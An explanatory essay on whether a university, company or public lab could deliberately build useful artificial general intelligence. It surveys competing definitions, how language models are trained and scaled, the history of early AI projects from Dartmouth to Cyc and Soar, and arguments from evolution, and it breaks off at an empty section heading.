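# Could a university or research lab build a useful artificial general intelligence on purpose?

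## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people do, from drafting a contract to planning an experiment. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. The goal of building general intelligence is as old as AI research, which took its name from a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he still updates, that most researchers turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. He says calls to return to it grew louder only between about 2004 and 2007.

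According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and could replace a person in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001.

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a research group could build a useful artificial general intelligence on purpose, because "general", "useful", "on purpose" and even "research group" each have several meanings. People have argued since September 2026 about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already qualifies, and their answers depend in part on which meanings they have in mind.

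### What counts as general

The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must do better than people at more than half of the work they get paid for, with little supervision. It could qualify without ever having an original scientific idea, but not if it needed close direction, however good its work. The definition also includes manual work, so anyone applying it literally has to decide how much of the economy consists of nursing, building and cooking.

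OpenAI's wording has varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated", a weaker condition than the Charter's "highly autonomous". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a company web page, describes systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. *Our principles*, by the chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

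Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He argues that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure of having built it until a machine matches the full range of what brains have done. As a test, he proposes training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would want several feats of that order, followed by an exhaustive search for weaknesses, because a system that solves Olympiad problems but gets reworded elementary arithmetic wrong lacks the consistency of a human mathematician.

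In January 2026 he added physical intelligence, the kind that athletes have, to his definition in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). Kantrowitz said that others would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have produced new theories of physics, so doing so is within human ability, even if it is rare. The definition also matters for interpreting his forecasts. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. By October, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he had shortened that to two or three years while still requiring the full range of human cognition.

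*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies systems by breadth and performance instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance has five levels: Emerging, Competent (at the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th), Exceptional (99th, called Virtuoso in an earlier version) and Superhuman (better than everyone). AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, counts as Superhuman but narrow. To count as general, a system does not need a body, but it must hold its level over a wide range of cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

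The grid changes the question from "is it AGI?" to "AGI at which level?", which is an improvement in some ways. But Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guess that it will be very high and short of 100%. They point out that a critic can refute a claim to some level by finding tasks that people typically manage and the system does not, while a supporter can only keep adding to the list of tasks the system passes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a finer scale of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the grid has only two values for breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making generality explicit, but notes that it has no fixed procedure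 for revision and that revision stays tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

Burnell and colleagues, from the same laboratory, have since proposed a way to take the measurements. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test a system on private tasks that an independent party has checked. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system beats in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This is a lower standard than the grid's skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten domains, but compares the machine with a well-educated adult. On that scale GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 57%, and long-term memory was among its weakest areas.

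Much of the disagreement is about which human the machine has to match. Imagine a system that does nine in ten office jobs better than the people who hold them, but has never produced a new theory or handled a physical object. It is probably AGI under the Charter, if office work makes up enough of the economy, but plainly not under Hassabis's definition. It might be Expert or Exceptional AGI on the grid, depending on how many failures the examiner allows.

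All of these definitions use people as the standard, but Wang lists meanings of "general" that do not. One requires a system to be able to solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. This definition is mathematically exact, but AIXI, the best-known design that fits it, is uncomputable. Another requires only that a system can try to solve any problem it can represent, whether or not it succeeds. Because researchers have not agreed on a definition, Wang treats every announcement that AGI has arrived as a personal opinion.

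### Why "useful" is a separate test

A useful system does work that people want done, reliably enough and within the limits they set. AlphaFold is useful without being general. A system can also be general without being useful, since a test can reward abilities that nobody needs from a machine. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, noted that a child's ability to repeat back a long string of digits goes along with other intellectual abilities, but the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. He expected a high IQ score to be only weakly related to a program's usefulness.

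Performance in a test can also exceed performance on the job. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best work. Speed matters too. Burnell and colleagues compare a system that fixes a software bug in one minute with one that takes six hours. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and insist that cognitive tests cannot replace trying the system in the actual workflow.

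Builders must also choose how much autonomy to give the machine. Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but a group could build AGI and use it only as a consultant. The group would have succeeded by Morris and colleagues' grid, but it is doubtful whether the machine would qualify under the Charter, whose definition includes autonomy.

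### Three senses of "deliberately"

In the plainest sense, a project is deliberate if general intelligence is its stated goal. OpenAI's Charter commits it to "attempt to directly build" AGI, so its attempt is deliberate whether or not it succeeds. The alternative is that general intelligence arises as a by-product of work on something else, such as machine translation.

A stronger demand is that the builders know beforehand which steps will produce AGI, as an engineer does with a bridge. A laboratory can aim at AGI for years without knowing all of them. McCarthy thought nobody had such a list of steps for AI. In his opinion, computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier "if only we knew how to program them", and most of his colleagues believed that the field needed fundamentally new ideas, so nobody could say when it would succeed. Hassabis has a clearer idea of the steps. He is sure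 that today's large models will be a key component of AGI, but he told Kantrowitz that it will probably take one or two more big breakthroughs first, possibly in continual learning or memory.

Building an AGI on purpose also means controlling the result, so that the builders get the system they meant to build and it behaves as they intended. A group might choose the goal and find a route that works, but still lack this control. Altman expects AI's emergent behaviours, which nobody designed in, to become harder to predict as the technology advances. This matters to a group that wants something useful, because a machine that does not stay within the limits people set fails part of the test of usefulness.

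### How a present-day model gets made

The way a neural network works helps show why following a recipe for building one is different from controlling the outcome. A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers that represent a piece of text or an image go in, pass through many layers of simple units, and come out as other numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. A large model has many billions of these adjustable numbers, which are called parameters.

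Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters. It starts from random values, runs examples through the network and measures the error, called the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times with new examples.

A language model goes through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, so confident wrong guesses produce the largest losses. The parameters come to encode some chemistry and French because doing so improves the predictions, even though learning them is not an explicit goal of the procedure.

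Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, often with a round of training on worked examples in between. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, scores them. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining gives the model breadth, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards finishing tasks in ways its developers reward, which may not be exactly what they wanted.

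Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For pretraining, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb: six operations per parameter per token, or *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Pretraining a modest model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Developers can estimate in advance what extra compute will buy, at least in loss, from a scaling law. This is a regularity that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. In its simplest form,

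*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, *C*₀ a constant fitted to the data, and α the exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put α at about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for models whose size suits the compute available. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. If the loss was 2.0 before, it is now about 1.78, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token has gone from 13.5% to about 17%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Later versions of the law add a constant that the loss cannot go below, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

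The formula covers only prediction error. Researchers have to find out separately which abilities appear at a given loss, and whether those abilities amount to general intelligence under any of the definitions above.

### Who would do the building

A university lab is a research group inside a university. Grants provide most of its funding, and students and faculty do most of the work. A company lab is a company or part of one, like Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. A non-profit lab has no shareholders and depends on donations, grants or its own earnings. A public consortium is a large research body that governments fund and many institutions share, like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

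Organisations can move between these categories. DeepMind started in 2010 as an independent company and Google bought it four years later, as AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) recounts. OpenAI began as a non-profit. Brockman and Sutskever explain that it created a new entity, OpenAI LP, in particular to raise more capital for building AGI. A success by OpenAI today would therefore be evidence about company labs, and only indirectly about the non-profit it started as.

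The table shows how the answer could differ between builders. The left-hand column lists suppositions about what AGI requires, and the other entries follow from how each kind of builder is funded.

| Suppose AGI requires... | University lab | Company lab | Non-profit lab | Public consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a new idea that a few people can test on modest hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
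| computing that costs billions of dollars | No, on ordinary grants | Yes, if investors pay | Only with exceptional donors | Yes, if governments pay |
| decades of work with nothing to sell | Yes, if grants keep coming | Only with very patient owners | Yes, if donations last | Yes, if governments stay committed |

The answer also depends on whether a group has to be first or can match a level of capability others have already reached. A group that is catching up may be able to start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and build on, and so avoid paying for much of the pretraining.

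## What happened when universities and governments tried?

In the first few decades of AI research, most of the people who wanted to build a general machine intelligence worked at universities, mostly with government funding. None of them succeeded. Whether that should discourage a university today depends on why they failed, so it matters what each group aimed for, what resources it had and what it produced.

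### One summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months to try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The four proposers thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". That was a much weaker claim than promising a thinking machine, but it was still a lot to expect from one summer.

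The proposers thought the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of the machines. McCarthy still held this view in 2007. The proposal's seven topics included "neuron nets", and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in such a network.

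The Rockefeller Foundation found the subject hard to grasp and approved only half of a rather modest request, according to *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017). In *Oral History of John McCarthy*, McCarthy told Nilsson (2007) that he had heard about Defense Department workshops and thought that enough clever people in one place could make substantial progress in a few months, a hope he called "very much over optimistic" in hindsight. By his account, the participants came and went during the summer and were almost certainly never all there together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were further ahead than anyone else, came for just a few days.

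Some good came of the workshop. McCarthy picked up the idea of list processing from Newell and Simon and later built the programming language LISP around it. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should only attempt statements that hold in a diagram, and IBM hired a physicist to try this. But McCarthy later said that the workshop had accomplished little. In the memoir *John McCarthy*, Nilsson (2012) quotes two colleagues who judged that its main achievement was to commit four researchers to founding a discipline.

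*AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the Dartmouth proposal, recommends judging old predictions only by what people knew at the time. That makes the optimism of 1955 easier to forgive, since hardly anyone had yet tried these problems and found out how hard they were. But the optimism lasted, and many researchers of the period expected human-level machine intelligence within twenty years, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* covers several early forecasts, including Simon's prediction in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Computers took about forty years to reach that level.

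### The laboratories that ARPA paid for

MIT's AI project started with a chance meeting in a corridor. McCarthy and Minsky had just decided they wanted a project when Jerome Wiesner, head of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, walked by and asked what they needed. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner also gave them six mathematics students whom he had promised to support from a military contract but had no plans for. McCarthy told Nilsson that a couple of the students worked on a LISP compiler and one wrote a program for chess endings, but that for their doctorates they turned to pure mathematical logic and ignored his suggestions.

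In the 1960s, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided much larger sums. *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989) describes its funding of McCarthy's work at Stanford, where he moved in 1962. He began with a small contract, which he supposed had paid for people, nearly all of them students. He then applied for a great deal more, partly to buy a PDP-6, a computer with enough memory for the logical reasoning programs he had in mind. He reckoned it cost about as much as employing thirty people for a year. ARPA wanted detailed proposals and never granted the full amount, but nobody there tried to influence how he used the money he received. At Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, ARPA funded computer science as a whole, without setting aside money for AI. MIT's AI researchers shared a grant for several years with Project MAC,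 which developed ways for many people to use one computer.

In those years universities had more resources than companies did. McCarthy recalled that the AI projects at IBM and two government-funded laboratories each had two or three people and no computer of its own. IBM ended its AI research in 1959, allegedly in part because machines as clever as people were bad for its image, and officially did none until 1983.

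According to Coefficient Giving, the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that Stanford's project set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The targets McCarthy described to Aspray were much more modest, and he missed those too. In his first proposal, McCarthy said that within a couple of years a robot would assemble a Heathkit, a home electronics kit that needed wiring and soldering. In 1989 he said nobody had done it yet.

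Stanford's robot assembled the water pump of a Model T Ford. The laboratory also did early work on computer typesetting, speech recognition, computer music and graphical interfaces, and people who had been there later won sixteen Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, according to Nilsson. Elsewhere, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, and the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that reasoned about its surroundings. *A brief history of AI* (2021) lists both among the successes of AI's "first summer".

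ARPA's funding was excellent value as support for computer science, but it produced little progress toward general intelligence. McCarthy (1978) acknowledged how limited that progress was in *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article that reviewed the best programs of the day. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could follow English instructions about coloured blocks in a simulated world. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic compounds, and MYCIN helped doctors diagnose bacterial infections. Each worked in a very narrow domain, and none had a general view of the world. McCarthy wrote that changing what a program did was "as though all education were by brain surgery", because somebody had to understand the program thoroughly and alter it in several places.

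### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's estimate

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded research. He blamed much of the disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grew so fast that methods that worked on toy problems became hopeless on larger ones.

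An example in McCarthy's article shows the problem. Suppose a chess program considers the seven most plausible moves in each position. If it looks four moves ahead, it has 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions to evaluate. If it looks eight moves ahead, it has 7⁸, or about 5.8 million. Programmers had found a partial remedy, the alpha-beta method. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move. If it examines moves in the best possible order, this reduces 2,401 positions to 97, and 5.8 million to about 4,800. The method can therefore double how far ahead the program looks for roughly the same work. But the count still grows exponentially, and ordinary life offers many more than seven options at a time.

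In a reply to Lighthill that Nilsson quotes, McCarthy conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and put its rate of solid progress above that of most social sciences and below that of many physical ones. This was a reasonable defence of AI as a science, but little comfort to a sponsor who expected products. DARPA withdrew its funding for a large-vocabulary speech recognition system after disappointing results. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) attributes the first "AI winter", a period when funding nearly disappeared, to this withdrawal, the failure of machine translation, the abandonment of neural networks and Lighthill's report.

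At the end of 1972, while making the case for more DARPA money, McCarthy estimated that reaching human-level intelligence would take "between five years and five hundred years", in effect telling his sponsor that nobody could plan the project. The range was so wide because he thought researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. He believed the field needed at least one major stroke of genius. If one was enough, the rest might take only a few years, but it might need many discoveries in succession.

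### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

Funding returned in the 1980s, this time for expert systems, programs like MYCIN that stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. In *Thinking About Thinking*, Johnson (1984) described that year's American AI convention in Austin, where corporate recruiters pursued researchers between sessions and companies advertised better brains. He also reported fears that businesses and the military, if disappointed, would cut off research funding again, which researchers already called an "AI winter".

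Japan's government made the biggest bet with its Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry launched in 1982 to build a new kind of computer. Programmers would state facts and rules in formal logic, and many processors working in parallel would derive the conclusions. Engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies did much of the work. The project was only partly an attempt at AGI. Its immediate product was hardware, which the planners hoped would support machines that could converse and reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* briefly records that the government stopped the project after about ten years because it had not achieved its goals.

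Cyc was a more direct attempt. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium that American computer companies had set up partly in answer to Japan, and it later became the main business of Cycorp, a company in Austin. Lenat wanted to solve a problem that McCarthy had described in 1978. One way to make an intelligent machine would be to teach it English and let it read textbooks and encyclopedias, but it would need some knowledge to begin with, and nobody had managed to give computers that knowledge in a general enough form. Lenat's staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical language, hoping the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

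Johnson reported that McCarthy hoped a sufficiently clever logic could generate common sense from perhaps 100,000 rules, whereas Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, thought it would take millions. Cyc's rules ran into the millions. The project was still running when Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) noted in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that it had done terrorism analysis and other work for US defence agencies. After 36 years, Lenat and his successors had built something that customers would pay for, but not a machine that could educate itself.

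### Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog

Cyc's builders concentrated on knowledge. Others thought the missing piece was the structure of the mind, and tried to build a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to work for any task, just as the same brain handles cooking and algebra.

Newell's version was Soar. His first well-known program, the Logic Theorist of the 1950s, simulated a small part of human thinking, and near the end of his career he wanted to simulate all of it. *Allen Newell*, a chapter of Pamela McCorduck's memoir *This Could Be Important*, explains how he and his students turned each level of a theory of cognition into working programs and adjusted them to fit what psychologists knew. Soar treats every task as a search through possible steps towards a goal. When its rules don't determine the next step, it treats choosing one as a smaller problem and stores the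 answer as a new rule to use again. McCorduck recalls elsewhere in the memoir that Newell died of cancer in his sixties with much of this work unfinished. One of his former students, John Laird, continued it at the University of Michigan and in a spin-off company that sells military applications.

ACT-R, which John Anderson leads at Carnegie Mellon, has separate memories for facts and skills. Its purpose is mainly scientific, and psychologists use it to model how people learn and perform particular tasks. OpenCog, led by Ben Goertzel, most explicitly aims to build AGI. It is an open-source project that applies several methods, including logical inference and a way of evolving programs, to one shared store of knowledge. Goertzel's other project, SingularityNET, uses some of OpenCog's technology.

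These were small efforts. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed all three, along with Cyc, as "medium" (roughly 15 to 30 full-time people) or smaller. Soar and ACT-R received US military money, mostly for basic research. All three architectures lasted for many years, and ACT-R has been useful to psychologists, but none became a system that could do most of the cognitive work people do.

### How many projects were there?

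The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to count every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 2020.

Both surveys used public information, such as papers, conference proceedings and websites. In 2020 the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project if it was working towards AGI and had shown any activity in the previous three years, even if that activity showed no technical progress. The first survey had missed many of the extra projects found in 2020. Adding the missed projects raised the 2017 total from 45 to 70, so the field had barely grown.

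The table compares the original 2017 list, the expanded 2017 list and the 2020 list, all classified by the 2020 rules. Some projects belong to two kinds of institution or have more than one stated goal, and the table leaves out the rarer goals.

| | 2017, original list | 2017, expanded list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| **Institution** | | | |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
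| University or other academic body | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Stated goal** | | | |
| Benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Make a profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Not clear | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| **Size (approximate full-time staff)** | | | |
| Small (5 or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
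| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The number of academic AGI projects fell from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020, while interest in AI was booming. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this mainly to project leaders leaving, often for other AI work. Twelve projects on the 2017 list were inactive by 2020, and eight of those had a leader at a university. One of them ended when its leaders retired, and the researchers expected more to end as other senior professors retired.

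Stated goals also differ by institution. Twelve of the 15 academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge, while 26 of the 45 corporate ones said they wanted to benefit humanity. Only three projects of any kind listed profit as a goal, which probably reflects what companies choose to say on their websites. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, the institute's own summary, makes the same point and adds that the surveys found no large government project, military or civilian, to build AGI.

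The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic attempts to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both headquartered in Lausanne. The Human Brain Project had European Union funding and institutions in 19 countries. So academics had been able to assemble a large AGI project, though one that relied on copying biology. Some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby.

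These figures show who was trying to build AGI but little about their progress, which the researchers did not assess. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI, because otherwise deep learning would have dominated the list. They searched mainly in English and regard 72 as a minimum.

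### Would more money have helped?

These attempts were small, so more money might have helped. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a survey that Seth Baum and colleagues conducted at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers aiming at general intelligence. They asked 21 participants when AI would reach several milestones, first with existing funding and then with a hypothetical extra $100 billion. The extra money changed the estimates by only a few years. The median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a person, by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

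This is weak evidence. Because of a typing error, the question sometimes offered $1 billion, which might pay for a few good laboratories, instead of $100 billion, which is more than most countries' research budgets. Only 21 people took part, six of them still doctoral students, and AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than other experts. Nobody in 2009 had seen what happens when a laboratory spends billions of dollars on one model. But the answers do show that people who worked on AGI then did not think money was the main thing holding them back. A strong majority expected the decisive contribution to come from designs that combined several approaches, as OpenCog did.

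McCarthy seems to have thought much the same. He is famously quoted as joking that success in AI would take "1.7 Einsteins", two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project's funding. The quotation is second-hand; BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates it to 1978 but gives no source. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in wartime dollars, so McCarthy's share would be about $600 million, which would be easier to find than nearly nine of the greatest physicists in history.

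McCarthy's later statements suggest that he never gave up on his original idea of AI, although BBVA OpenMind presents the remark as the moment when he did. In 1984 he told Johnson that the problem might yet "fall to brilliance so that all we lack is one Einstein". He thought it more likely that AI was a difficult science like genetics, in which about a century passed between Mendel's experiments and the discovery of DNA's structure. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many colleagues to redefine AI in ways that ruled out the original goal.

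### Was it the universities or the methods?

There are good reasons to doubt that a university could build an artificial general intelligence. Wiesner's six students wrote the theses they wanted to write, and McCarthy let researchers at the Stanford laboratory pursue many different ideas. That freedom helped produce sixteen Turing Awards, but it's a poor way to finish one enormous system, which needs people to spend years on parts that will never make a good thesis. University projects also depended heavily on one or two professors, as the 2020 survey shows, and they kept losing people. In 1984 American universities were producing only 25 to 30 AI doctorates a year, and Daniel Bobrow, who edited the field's main journal, told Johnson that Bell Labs would have hired them all if it could. Minsky estimated that fewer than a hundred people were doing theoretical work.

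But other organisations did no better with the same ideas, which suggests that universities were not the problem. IBM gave up after a few years. Japan had a national programme with industrial engineers, and Cyc had a company with one settled plan and decades to carry it out. Like the universities, they had people write down knowledge and rules of reasoning for a machine to apply. Better management would not have made the resulting programs more general. In remarks on his 1971 Turing Award lecture, which Normand reads aloud in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy said it had been obvious since 1958 that AI programs lacked generality.

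The computers were also far too slow for any organisation, however rich or well run, to use the method that developers use now. Pretraining even a modest language model of 10 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A very good computer of the mid-1960s, performing a million operations a second, would have needed about 380 million years.

McCarthy, who blamed the programs and not the machines, would have objected that the calculation rules out only today's method. It does not prove him wrong, since nobody knows the least computing that general intelligence requires. Cyc and Soar give a better reason to doubt that slow computers explain everything. Both ran from the 1980s into the 2020s, while computers became many thousands of times faster, and neither became general, so their approach, at least, was probably at fault. That explanation does not fit neural networks, which were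 on the Dartmouth list in 1955. Researchers largely abandoned them during the first winter, but academics later supplied many of the inventions behind deep learning.

The second explanation therefore accounts for more of the record, because it covers the company and the government programme as well as the universities. But the universities may still be partly at fault. The habits that made their laboratories good at inventing things and bad at finishing them had little to do with the speed of computers such as the PDP-6. Nobody has separated the two explanations by running a university project with a method that works and enough computing to use it.

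## Can general intelligence be reached by aiming at it?

Neural networks, which researchers largely abandoned in the 1970s, are the basis of today's leading AI systems. Most of the people who revived and improved them were working on narrower problems than general intelligence, such as recognising photographs or translating English into French. This history is relevant to a dispute about whether aiming at general intelligence helps. Some people argue that engineers should be able to build it on purpose because evolution produced it by accident. Others think the goal is too distant to guide research, and one group of researchers claims to have proved that the main method, learning from data, cannot work.

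### Evolution managed it blindly

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short version of the argument from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long (by which he means within centuries).
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something like a war or a ban gets in the way.

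The second premise rests on the idea that engineers have foresight and evolution did not, so engineers should be able to reach the same result much faster. Hans Moravec made the same point with flight, noting that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Chalmers thought the argument made a reasonable initial case, but he listed ways to resist it. Evolution might have needed a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He also said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, because he thought the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

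Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, considered whether evolution produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation would observe this however bad the odds were, so the observation is not obviously evidence that the odds were good.

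How much it does tell us depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then puts ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. A woman who knows this finds that she is in room 7. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for outcomes with more people. She then starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of tails, and learning her room number brings the odds back to even.

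The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains vastly more observers like us, so under this assumption we should be almost certain that it evolves easily, even if other evidence favors the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will find it suspicious to reach such a strong conclusion about biology without any biological evidence. The self-sampling assumption does require such evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest two places to look for it.

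Evolution produced intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors, which it did not have to do for humans to exist. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use. Crows and elephants did too, along their own lines. This makes it unlikely that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal took extraordinary luck.

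Timing also provides evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose burglars have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. If some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour, the successful burglars will have spent roughly equal times on each of those, and will have had about the same amount of time left over. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Because so much time remains, there were probably few such hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. If there had been seven, only 21% of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did. Under the same model, we can say with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

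Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck does not seriously weaken the argument, but two gaps remain. The ancestor that all these clever animals share already had a nervous system, so evolving one could have been the lucky step. And even if intelligence evolved fairly easily, the claim that engineers will also produce it fairly easily needs separate support.

Simply rerunning evolution on a computer would close the second gap, but the sums are discouraging. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, and allow ten times as many, 10²⁵, for all animals together. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would have to perform

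10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's full range, from cruder to finer simulations, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although the figures they list multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25. Today's developers avoided the problem by training on text written by people, whose brains had already evolved.

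The evolutionary argument gives a laboratory some reason to think that general intelligence can be reached. It is much weaker evidence that aiming at general intelligence is the way to reach it, because evolution produced it without aiming at it.

### The trouble with distant goals

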